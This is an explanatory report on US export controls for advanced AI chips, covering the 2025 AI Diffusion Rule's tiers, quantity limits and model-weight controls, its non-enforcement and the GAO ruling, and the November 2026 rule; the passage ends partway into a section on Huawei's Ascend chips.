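# The end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the US remote-access chip rule of November 2026

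## How US export controls on AI chips work

Under US export controls, a company needs government permission to send the most powerful AI chips to many foreign buyers. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed most of it through a new rule (the November 2026 rule). The new rule also restricts large-scale remote use of advanced chips by companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and requires licenses for chips going to five more countries. Access to these chips matters because developers need them in large numbers to train and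 run advanced AI models. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS named weapons development and cyber-espionage among the activities such models could support.

### BIS and its regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR, 15 CFR parts 730–774) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act directs BIS to control items that could serve threatening military programs or the spread of weapons of mass destruction (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A passage in the act also calls for the government to consider the effect on the US economy before using export controls, and companies cite it to BIS when they think a control goes too far.

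BIS has issued most of its chip controls as interim final rules. An agency usually publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a binding rule. With an interim final rule, it puts the text into force first and may revise it after reading the comments. Several commenters objected to this practice after the first chip controls of 2022. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts. The AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule are both interim final rules, and BIS is taking comments on the second until January 19, 2027. BIS can also set a compliance date later than the effective date. Its foundry rule took effect on January 16, 2025, but exporters had until January 31 to comply.

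BIS now writes "advanced SI semiconductors" where it used to write about AI chips, because Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes and regulations keep the old wording until they are amended, so both terms can appear in the EAR. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the order defines SI using the existing statutory definition of AI.

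### Which chips the controls cover

BIS assigns each type of item on its Commerce Control List an Export Control Classification Number. AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. Some products are mainly classified as something else, such as encryption equipment, but still meet the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds. BIS gave these their own paragraphs ending in ".z" (such as 5A992.z) so that the same controls would apply. Items in all these categories are called advanced computing items.

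Classification under 3A090 depends on the performance of a single chip, which BIS measures as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, a step that neural networks repeat over and over. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers involved. Chipmakers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a datasheet already includes the factor of two, and TPP is that speed times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

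Nvidia's H100, a data center chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the version made for large servers:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which would double the TPP, but this is a "sparse" speed. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains that sparse speeds depend on methods for running neural networks more efficiently, which tend to reduce accuracy somewhat. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, which doesn't rely on these methods.

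A chip falls into 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled category, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is over three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test makes it harder to get around the control by combining many small but efficient chips. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below these levels.

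BIS also adds up the TPP of many chips to set quantity limits. One million TPP is about 63 H100s, or about 28 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. A standard server with eight H100s has a total TPP of about 127,000.

### When a shipment needs a license

Shipping a server from California to a distributor in Singapore is an export. If the distributor sends it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if a Malaysian data center operator then hands it over to another Malaysian company, that is a transfer (in-country). BIS can require a license at each step. A change in the item's end use also counts as an in-country transfer, so a chip can need a new license even if it stays in the same rack.

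Some license requirements depend only on the country an item is going to (destination-based controls), and others on what the item is for (end-use controls). For AI chips, BIS also relies heavily on a headquarters test, which applies the control to a company based on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the chips are. The control therefore still applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

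End-use controls usually apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR defines knowledge to include awareness that the use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by choosing not to ask. BIS expects an exporter that sees a warning sign, or "red flag", to investigate and, if doubt remains, to request an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

A license exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item under set conditions without applying for a license. One example is Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in 2023. It covers some less powerful data center chips and some high-end gaming chips. Exporters using it must notify BIS before shipping to China.

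If no exception fits, the exporter must apply for a license, and the outcome depends a lot on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is expected to refuse unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, so the requirement is close to a ban. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. BIS can therefore loosen a control considerably without changing the list of chips or countries. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

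BIS sorts countries into groups for destination-based controls. Country Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. When BIS extended the chip controls to these groups in October 2023, Vietnam and Kazakhstan were in D:1, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in D:4, and China, Russia and Iran in D:5. The groups overlap, and China was in all three. BIS exempted countries that also belong to groups A:5 or A:6, which consist of allies and partners. Israel, for example, was in both D:4 and A:6, so the destination-based chip controls did not apply to it.

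In these rules, "China" includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in D:5, so BIS names it separately. BIS extended the chip controls to Macau in January 2023 because it saw a risk that buyers there would pass items on to the mainland. Passing lawfully exported goods on to someone who could not have received them directly is called diversion.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designed the H100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so a chip can reach its buyer without entering the United States. US export law still applies to such a shipment under the foreign direct product rule, which can make a foreign-made item subject to the EAR because of how it was made.

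In rough terms, an AI chip must meet three conditions to fall under the rule. It must meet the performance thresholds for advanced computing items. It must be the "direct product" of certain technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a destination or company that the rule covers. If all three conditions hold, the chip is subject to the EAR just as if it had been shipped from the United States, and the sender has to check the ordinary license requirements.

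BIS judged it extremely challenging to make a chip above the thresholds without US technology, software or tools, so nearly every such chip meets the second condition. The destinations have been the more important limit. BIS began with China in 2022 and widened the scope to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it removed most of the rule's other provisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster called this a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

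### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS introduced the first of these controls on October 7, 2022. It created classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send items in them to China. BIS said China was using advanced computing to modernize its military and expand surveillance. The 2022 definition used both a chip's computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, so the definition did not cover them.

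A year later BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 definition could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it, and rewrote 3A090 around TPP and performance density. The rewrite also addressed an ambiguity in the old measure, which multiplied bit length by "operations" per second. Commenters had pointed out that BIS never defined an operation and that the industry had no consistent definition, and BIS agreed that the term was ambiguous.

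The October 2023 rule also reached many more countries. BIS was worried about diversion, so it required licenses for all of D:1, D:4 and D:5 (apart from the allies and partners in A:5 and A:6), though it meant to approve most applications from countries without an arms embargo. This was the position for the most advanced chips, leaving license exceptions aside:

| Where the chips were going | License required? | Review policy |
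|---|---|---|
| China, other D:5 countries, Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Other D:1 or D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia or Vietnam | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, in any country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Other buyers elsewhere, such as in Germany, Malaysia or Brazil | Generally no | None |

BIS added the worldwide headquarters test because it expected Chinese companies to set up cloud services or servers in third countries. But the test depended on who received the chips. A Chinese company could not easily buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but BIS had no equally explicit license requirement for a Malaysian company that bought the same chips and rented out their computing power.

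The rule in the last row of the table left another gap in the controls. An exporter generally needed no license to sell to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore that appeared unconnected to China, so BIS had no application to review before the chips shipped. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, but these did not change who could buy finished chips in those countries.

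By January 2025, BIS considered its controls effective but acknowledged that they had not entirely prevented diversion. It had seen persistent attempts to evade them through intermediaries and shell companies, and it cited public reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also described efforts to use advanced chips in data centers around the world. BIS responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a license requirement would apply to every country, with exceptions for transactions it considered low-risk.

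## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, one week before President Biden left office. The rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), made two main changes to the EAR. It extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips (those in 3A090.a, and the servers that contain them) to every country. It also created a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. Much of the rest of the text sets out ways to get chips without a license, or with a license that BIS would normally grant. The options open to a buyer depended on where it was located, where it was headquartered and how much computing power it wanted.

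### Three groups of countries

BIS named 18 low-risk destinations besides the United States. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies, in its view, would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

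A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies in this allied group keep buying chips without a license. The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the group or to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. If a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS before shipping.

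The exception covered only companies that were both located and headquartered in the group. A German firm could use it for a data center in Frankfurt but not for one in Mumbai. An Indian firm could not use it in either city.

BIS kept its strict rules for the arms-embargoed countries (D:5) and Macau, and would normally refuse a license. The law firm Perkins Coie listed 22 countries in D:5 at the time, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Venezuela.

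The remaining countries, roughly 150, formed a middle group that included India, Brazil, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Saudi Arabia and Vietnam had needed licenses since 2023, so for them the main change was a limit on quantity. The change was bigger for countries such as Poland, Israel and Brazil, where most buyers had needed no license. Commentators usually called the allied group Tier 1, the middle group Tier 2 and the arms-embargoed countries Tier 3.

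The quantity limits did not apply to some exports. BIS extended an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, could go to any buyer not located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A new exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, let private companies outside those places receive chips in order to develop, produce or store advanced computing items. This was meant to protect supply chains, since many chips pass through foreign factories and warehouses before reaching a customer. Recipients could not use the chips to train AI models.

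### The quantity limits

A buyer in the middle group had three main ways to get data center chips: a license exception for small quantities, an ordinary license that counted against a national allocation, and validated end user status. The limits were set in TPP, but nearly all of them convert to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS calculated them in H100s.

The exception for small quantities, called Low Processing Performance, allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. An ultimate parent company and its subsidiaries shared one allowance, which covered purchases from all sellers combined. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and get a certificate that the buyer was still under its limit. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), the seller also had to notify BIS in advance. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License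 Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a company headquartered in the allied group could count its purchases against the allowance of another company that would operate the chips.

Above that level, a buyer needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse further applications. This allocation covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. It limited installed chips, so a chip that failed or left the country made room for another. BIS counted only the chips it had licensed, which excluded chips that had arrived before 2025 and purchases under the small-quantity exception.

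BIS required a purchase order with each application and limited most of these licenses to one year, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS also promised to publish each country's running total. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips could have its country's allocation doubled, to about 100,000 H100s. The list of countries with doubled allocations was empty when the rule came out.

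Every country in the middle group got the same allocation, regardless of size. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, criticized the rule for giving India and the Solomon Islands the same figure and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS.

The limits also counted computing power rather than the number of chips, so a country could have bought fewer chips if they were newer. A country buying only B200s would have reached its limit at about 22,000.

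### Validated end users

Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, a status BIS had opened to data centers in October 2024. BIS would vet the company once, and suppliers could then ship to its approved data centers without a license for each order. The AI Diffusion Rule split this status into a national and a universal version.

National status was open to companies from anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, and covered one country at a time. Each company had its own ceiling in each country, which rose over three years:

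| Period | Ceiling per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
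| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These figures are totals installed, not new purchases each quarter. BIS estimated how large a cluster would be needed to train the most advanced models and set the ceilings about 12 months behind that. Chips installed under these ceilings did not count against the national allocation, and several companies could hold national status in the same country, so the 50,000 figure was not a hard cap on a country's total computing power. A country with three such companies could have had almost a million H100s by 2027 if BIS approved all three.

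Only companies headquartered in the United States or the allied group could get Universal status. It let a company build data centers almost anywhere outside D:5 and Macau under a single authorization, as long as it told BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. A company, counted together with its parents and subsidiaries, could have at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the allied group, and at most 7% in any single country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

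Suppose a US cloud company owned computing power equal to one million H100s. At least 500,000 would have to be in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. To go above 70,000 in Malaysia, it would first have to build more in the United States or allied countries.

Both versions had demanding security conditions. Data centers had to meet standards associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's security level for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. They could have no windows in server areas and needed either roving guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year. Applicants for national status had to provide customer lists and explain how they could verify that chips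 had not left the country, for example by measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from nearby servers.

Validated companies also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries. The status was therefore a way both to protect US chips and to limit the market for Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

BIS was less clear about what foreign governments had to do. Its guidelines required an arrangement between the two governments for national status, but another passage said only that BIS might seek assurances before granting it.

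### A buyer in Poland

A hypothetical cloud company in Warsaw shows how the routes fit together.

Suppose the company orders 1,500 H100s in 2025. They have a total TPP of about 23.7 million, so the order fits within the small-quantity exception. The company signs the certificate and the seller notifies BIS. The company can buy about 200 more that year under the same exception.

The company now wants another 10,000 chips. At about 158 million TPP, this order is far too large for the exception, so the seller applies for a license and attaches the purchase order. BIS presumes approval if enough of Poland's allocation remains, but the order uses a fifth of the country's three-year total. Four more orders of that size, from any Polish buyers, would use up the rest. After that, BIS would refuse applications from every Polish company without validated status.

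The company now plans a data center with 100,000 H100s, twice the national allocation, for early 2026. It applies for national validated status, accepts the security conditions and submits to vetting by several US agencies. If BIS approves, the company can have up to 120,000 H100s in Poland in the first quarter of 2026, enough for the new data center and the 11,500 it already has. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives a similar example of a "company ABC" and explains that, after validation, the company's purchases no longer count against its host country's allocation. To build in Romania too, the Warsaw company would need a separate authorization with its own ceiling.

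### The control on model weights

BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for certain model weights and required a license to send them to any country. It did so because controlling chips does little good if someone can steal the finished model. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. Weights are digital files, so a thief can copy them around the world in moments.

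The classification covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. As a rough guide, an H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed (a realistic rate for a large training run) performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

Time needed = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds

Training a model at this level would take almost five years with the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-quantity exception, and about two months with 50,000, a whole national allocation in one place. The allocation limit alone would therefore not have kept middle-group countries from training such models, but BIS could attach conditions to licenses. BIS also barred validated end users from training 4E091 models outside the United States and the allied group without permission, although they could fine-tune existing ones within limits.

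BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, from the control on model weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for now the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small companies and independent researchers could build on open models, and safety researchers could study them. Developers could do a limited amount of extra training on an open model without bringing the result under the control.

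Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. Restricting a model's weights would achieve little when anyone could download a better model for free. The effective threshold would rise as open models improved.

BIS would presume denial of license applications to export controlled weights to recipients headquartered outside the United States and the allied group. Companies headquartered within those countries could use Artificial Intelligence Authorization, and could store weights in a middle-group country if the facility met the security requirements. These included keeping the weights on dedicated devices and limiting how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices.

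A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad using chips subject to the EAR. An Emirati company that trained a closed model above the threshold in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would need a US license to send the weights to Egypt. The control did not affect ordinary use of a model over the internet. A customer in Cairo could still use a US chatbot, or pay to build an application on it, because the weights stayed where they were.

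### Cloud providers that train models for foreign customers

A foreign company can rent chips from a US cloud provider, train a model on them and then export the weights. BIS did not require a license for the rental itself, but it added a red flag to its compliance guidance for cases where a provider helped train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered outside the United States and the allied group. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked liability for aiding a violation.

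BIS was particularly concerned about foreign companies' US subsidiaries. It saw a substantial risk that model weights given to such a subsidiary would end up with the parent company abroad, even though a transfer within the US is not obviously an export.

Cloud providers in allied countries faced a stricter limit if they bought chips under Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which required them to sign a certificate. Renting out those chips to train a 4E091 model for an Indian company, for instance, would have violated the certificate unless BIS had given permission. Validated end users faced a similar restriction. Both restrictions concerned large-scale training, and BIS told validated end users that they could still rent out computing power to run existing models.

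### The timetable

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. Shipments already on their way that day could continue under the old rules if they arrived by June 16. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet the detailed requirements for data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. They could use the new exceptions immediately, and BIS counted exports against the allocations from January 2025 onward. Comments were due by May 15, and BIS received 67. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that by then BIS had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

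### The Biden administration's case

The earlier chip controls were meant to stop even small numbers of chips from reaching China's military. BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule to control large numbers of chips going to countries that were not themselves targets. The rule's main premise was that the computing power used to train a model is a reasonable proxy for what the model can do. If so, the location of the biggest clusters largely determines who can develop the most capable models. Government experts expected models trained with about 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier, and US intelligence agencies had warned that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

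BIS argued that exporting chips or weights to any country created some risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer was trustworthy and its government was an ally. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where the chips were going and set security conditions. It would also slow the spread of the most advanced weights and largest clusters, giving governments and developers time to understand the risks of each new generation of models and work on safeguards.

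The administration did not want to stop exports. BIS wrote that foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that US firms would miss, and that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. It therefore offered validated status, and deliberately set the national allocations tight enough to give ambitious companies a reason to seek that status and accept its conditions.

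### Objections and replies

On the day the rule was announced, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, said that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken US competitiveness. He also objected that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. That objection was weak in practice because, although some gaming chips did fall under the worldwide license requirement, the exception for chips not meant for data centers covered most of their market.

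The complaint about process was stronger. BIS issued a complex global rule in the last week of the outgoing administration and asked for comments afterwards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, said the rule was issued without meaningful consultation with industry. BIS said the 120-day delay before compliance would give companies time to study the rule and comment. The delay also left the new administration to decide whether to go ahead with the rule.

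Cloud companies disagreed about how workable the rule was. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued against a draft in early January, warning that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft initially said it could comply, but in February its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits for middle-group countries while keeping the security standards. He worried that customers in countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates could no longer be sure of getting the computing power they needed and would turn to China instead.

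Governments in the middle group objected to being treated as less trustworthy than their neighbors. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some EU members, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but a company in Berlin that bought chips under the allied exception could not resell them to one in Warsaw without permission from BIS.

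Defenders replied that the limits would affect few buyers. The White House said that the small-quantity exception would cover the overwhelming majority of orders, including those from universities and hospitals. The ceilings for validated companies were also high for the time. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, one of the world's largest AI clusters, had about 100,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2024. But this did not fully answer Smith, because a company could not count on being validated. BIS gave no deadline for deciding on national applications, and its decisions might also depend on talks between governments.

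The most important disagreement was over whether China could supply the countries that the United States limited. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, pointed out that China had little capacity to export AI chips, since US controls on chipmaking equipment held back its production and its own companies wanted the chips it did make. This argument was strong for 2025 but less certain for the later years of the allocations. A government planning its national infrastructure might also worry about depending on the United States, which could change the limits at any time.

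Some supporters thought parts of the rule were too loose. In April 2025 the AI developer Anthropic backed the overall approach but asked BIS to lower the number of chips that middle-group buyers could get without a license, because smugglers might exploit this allowance. BIS capped the allowance for each buyer but not the number of buyers in a country, so a smuggler with ten apparently unrelated companies could have sought about 17,000 H100s a year without a license. Anthropic also wanted countries with strong data center security to be able to get more chips through agreements with the US government. Nvidia called the smuggling stories Anthropic cited "tall tales" and said that US companies should concentrate on innovation.

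## The May 2025 announcement that the rule would not be enforced

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS announced the decision in a short press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

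Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the new administration would share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS promised to publish a regulation formally rescinding the rule and to issue a replacement later. It gave no date for either and did not describe the replacement.

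The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) presented the decision as a response to complaints from the tech industry and other countries. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that it also coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates. The US and Emirati governments announced a partnership to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus there, reportedly with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the Emirates a national allocation of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, so a campus that size would have depended on validated end user status.

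### An unenforced rule is still a rule

To change its regulations, BIS has to publish an amendment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and it published none in May 2025. Announcing that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it therefore left the text unchanged. Companies still had a legal duty to comply, but BIS chose not to punish them if they didn't, and it could reverse that decision. BIS often issues interim final rules before taking comments, so it could have postponed the compliance date or removed the rule quickly. It did neither before the compliance date passed.

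BIS described its action inconsistently. It said in a PDF of the press release dated May 12 that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, but used the word "announced" on its website a day later. The department eventually explained that it had only begun the process of making a new rule.

It gave this explanation to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies and issues legal opinions for Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect, and gives Congress 60 days to reject them through a special procedure.

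GAO issued *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) on May 12, 2026, almost exactly a year after the press release. GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But the decision not to enforce the rule was final, and GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

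The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited a court test under which an agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone can sue an agency, not when Congress can review a rule. GAO also did not consider the instruction to enforcement staff provisional, since BIS had not issued a draft or asked for comments. The policy changed more than BIS's internal routines, because it suspended licensing and reporting requirements for every company the rule covered.

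GAO seems right on this last point. An agency with limited staff has to choose which violations to pursue, but BIS had ruled out every case in advance. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the department had undercut its own position by telling GAO that the move would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

The decision had little immediate effect because GAO cannot force an agency to act. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18, which the Senate has treated as opening the period for a vote of disapproval. But a resolution would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even if enacted, it would have canceled the non-enforcement policy without requiring BIS to bring any cases.

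### What companies were unsure of

Suppose a US supplier shipped 10,000 H100s to the hypothetical cloud company in Warsaw in June 2025. The published regulations required a license, but the older rules, which BIS apparently wanted companies to follow, did not. BIS was not enforcing the new requirement at the time. However, the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so until June 2030 a later administration could in principle have pursued the supplier for shipping without a license.

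The supplier would have replied that it relied on the press release. That would probably be a good defense, but a cautious company would not want to test it. Other companies could also be liable under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids buying, selling, using, financing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A bank that financed the Warsaw data center might have had to ask whether the chips there had arrived lawfully.

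Some advisers therefore told clients to keep following the rule as written. Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, told a BIS advisory committee in June 2025 that her advice would be "to comply with the rules as they are published". She noted that BIS officials were also promising tougher enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025).

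The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told clients that the earlier restrictions remained, including the license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the headquarters test. But at the same June meeting, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that some of its members were unsure whether the 2022 and 2023 rules still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 list of countries with a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, so exporters who wanted to follow the old rules had to look them up in an outdated version of the regulations.

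The rule had also created permissions, and it was unclear what "not enforcing" a permission would mean. For instance, the new exception for manufacturing let a company send chips to a private factory in Vietnam without the license that the 2023 rules would have required. Woolf said some companies had heard they could still use the new exceptions, which confused them because BIS planned to rescind the whole rule.

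BIS did not specifically address the control on model weights, so developers could not tell whether it would return in the replacement rule. Other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance, and BIS did not separate them from the rest of the rule in its press release. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster wrote that the validity of these parts had been unclear since the announcement. Withdrawing them might have meant that the earlier guidance applied again, or that BIS no longer held those views.

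### Training AI models for Chinese companies

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day as the press release. One was a policy statement about chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. These companies could get around the restrictions on buying chips by renting them in foreign data centers. BIS (2025) warned that helping them do so might require a license under its "catch-all" controls, which can apply to almost any item if the exporter knows it will contribute to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

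The warning covered sending chips to a cloud provider that would use them for this training, and switching chips already in a data center to that purpose. It also covered US persons who supported the training, for example under a service contract.

In each case, BIS required a license only if the company also had knowledge that the resulting model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Renting chips to a Chinese retailer to train a shopping assistant was therefore a reason to ask questions, but not a violation in itself. Renting them to a known supplier of Chinese military intelligence could be a violation. General-purpose models were harder to judge, because a model trained for ordinary customers could later serve the military. BIS said that access to the chips "has the potential to enable" dangerous uses, which is a weaker claim than the "high probability"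 that counts as knowledge under the EAR.

BIS also threatened to add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models, even if they had not violated the EAR. Suppliers generally need a license to send US technology to a listed company, so a cloud provider that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips might fear a listing more than a fine.

The policy statement covers only training, although BIS said in its press release that it was warning about both training and inference (running a finished model).

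### Warning signs of diversion

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave exporters a list of 11 new red flags and seven checks to make on new customers and cloud providers. Some of the red flags are obvious, such as a large order to a home address, or a supposed end user whose address is a law office. An exporter should also investigate if a data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips, or if a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

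BIS asked exporters to check when a customer was incorporated and who owned it, and to get a certificate describing the end user and the intended use. It also asked them to request a written statement from the data center that it could run the servers, and recommended site visits or independent audits to confirm this. BIS advised extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers. Ten megawatts is enough for about 7,000 H100s, if each uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

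Two of the red flags were very broad. One applied to any customer that had not received advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to customers whose purchases had risen significantly since then. Demand for AI chips soared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so many legitimate buyers would have matched one of these flags. Woolf said several of the red flags had raised new compliance questions and his association had asked BIS to publish answers.

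The guidance also suggested that BIS considered the 2023 rules current. BIS told exporters to warn customers that the chips needed a license for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from the exempt allies and partners, as they had under the 2023 rules. The published regulations, however, required a license for every country.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The remaining document concerned Chinese AI chips, especially Huawei's Ascend series. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warned that using these chips, even outside the United States, could violate US export controls.

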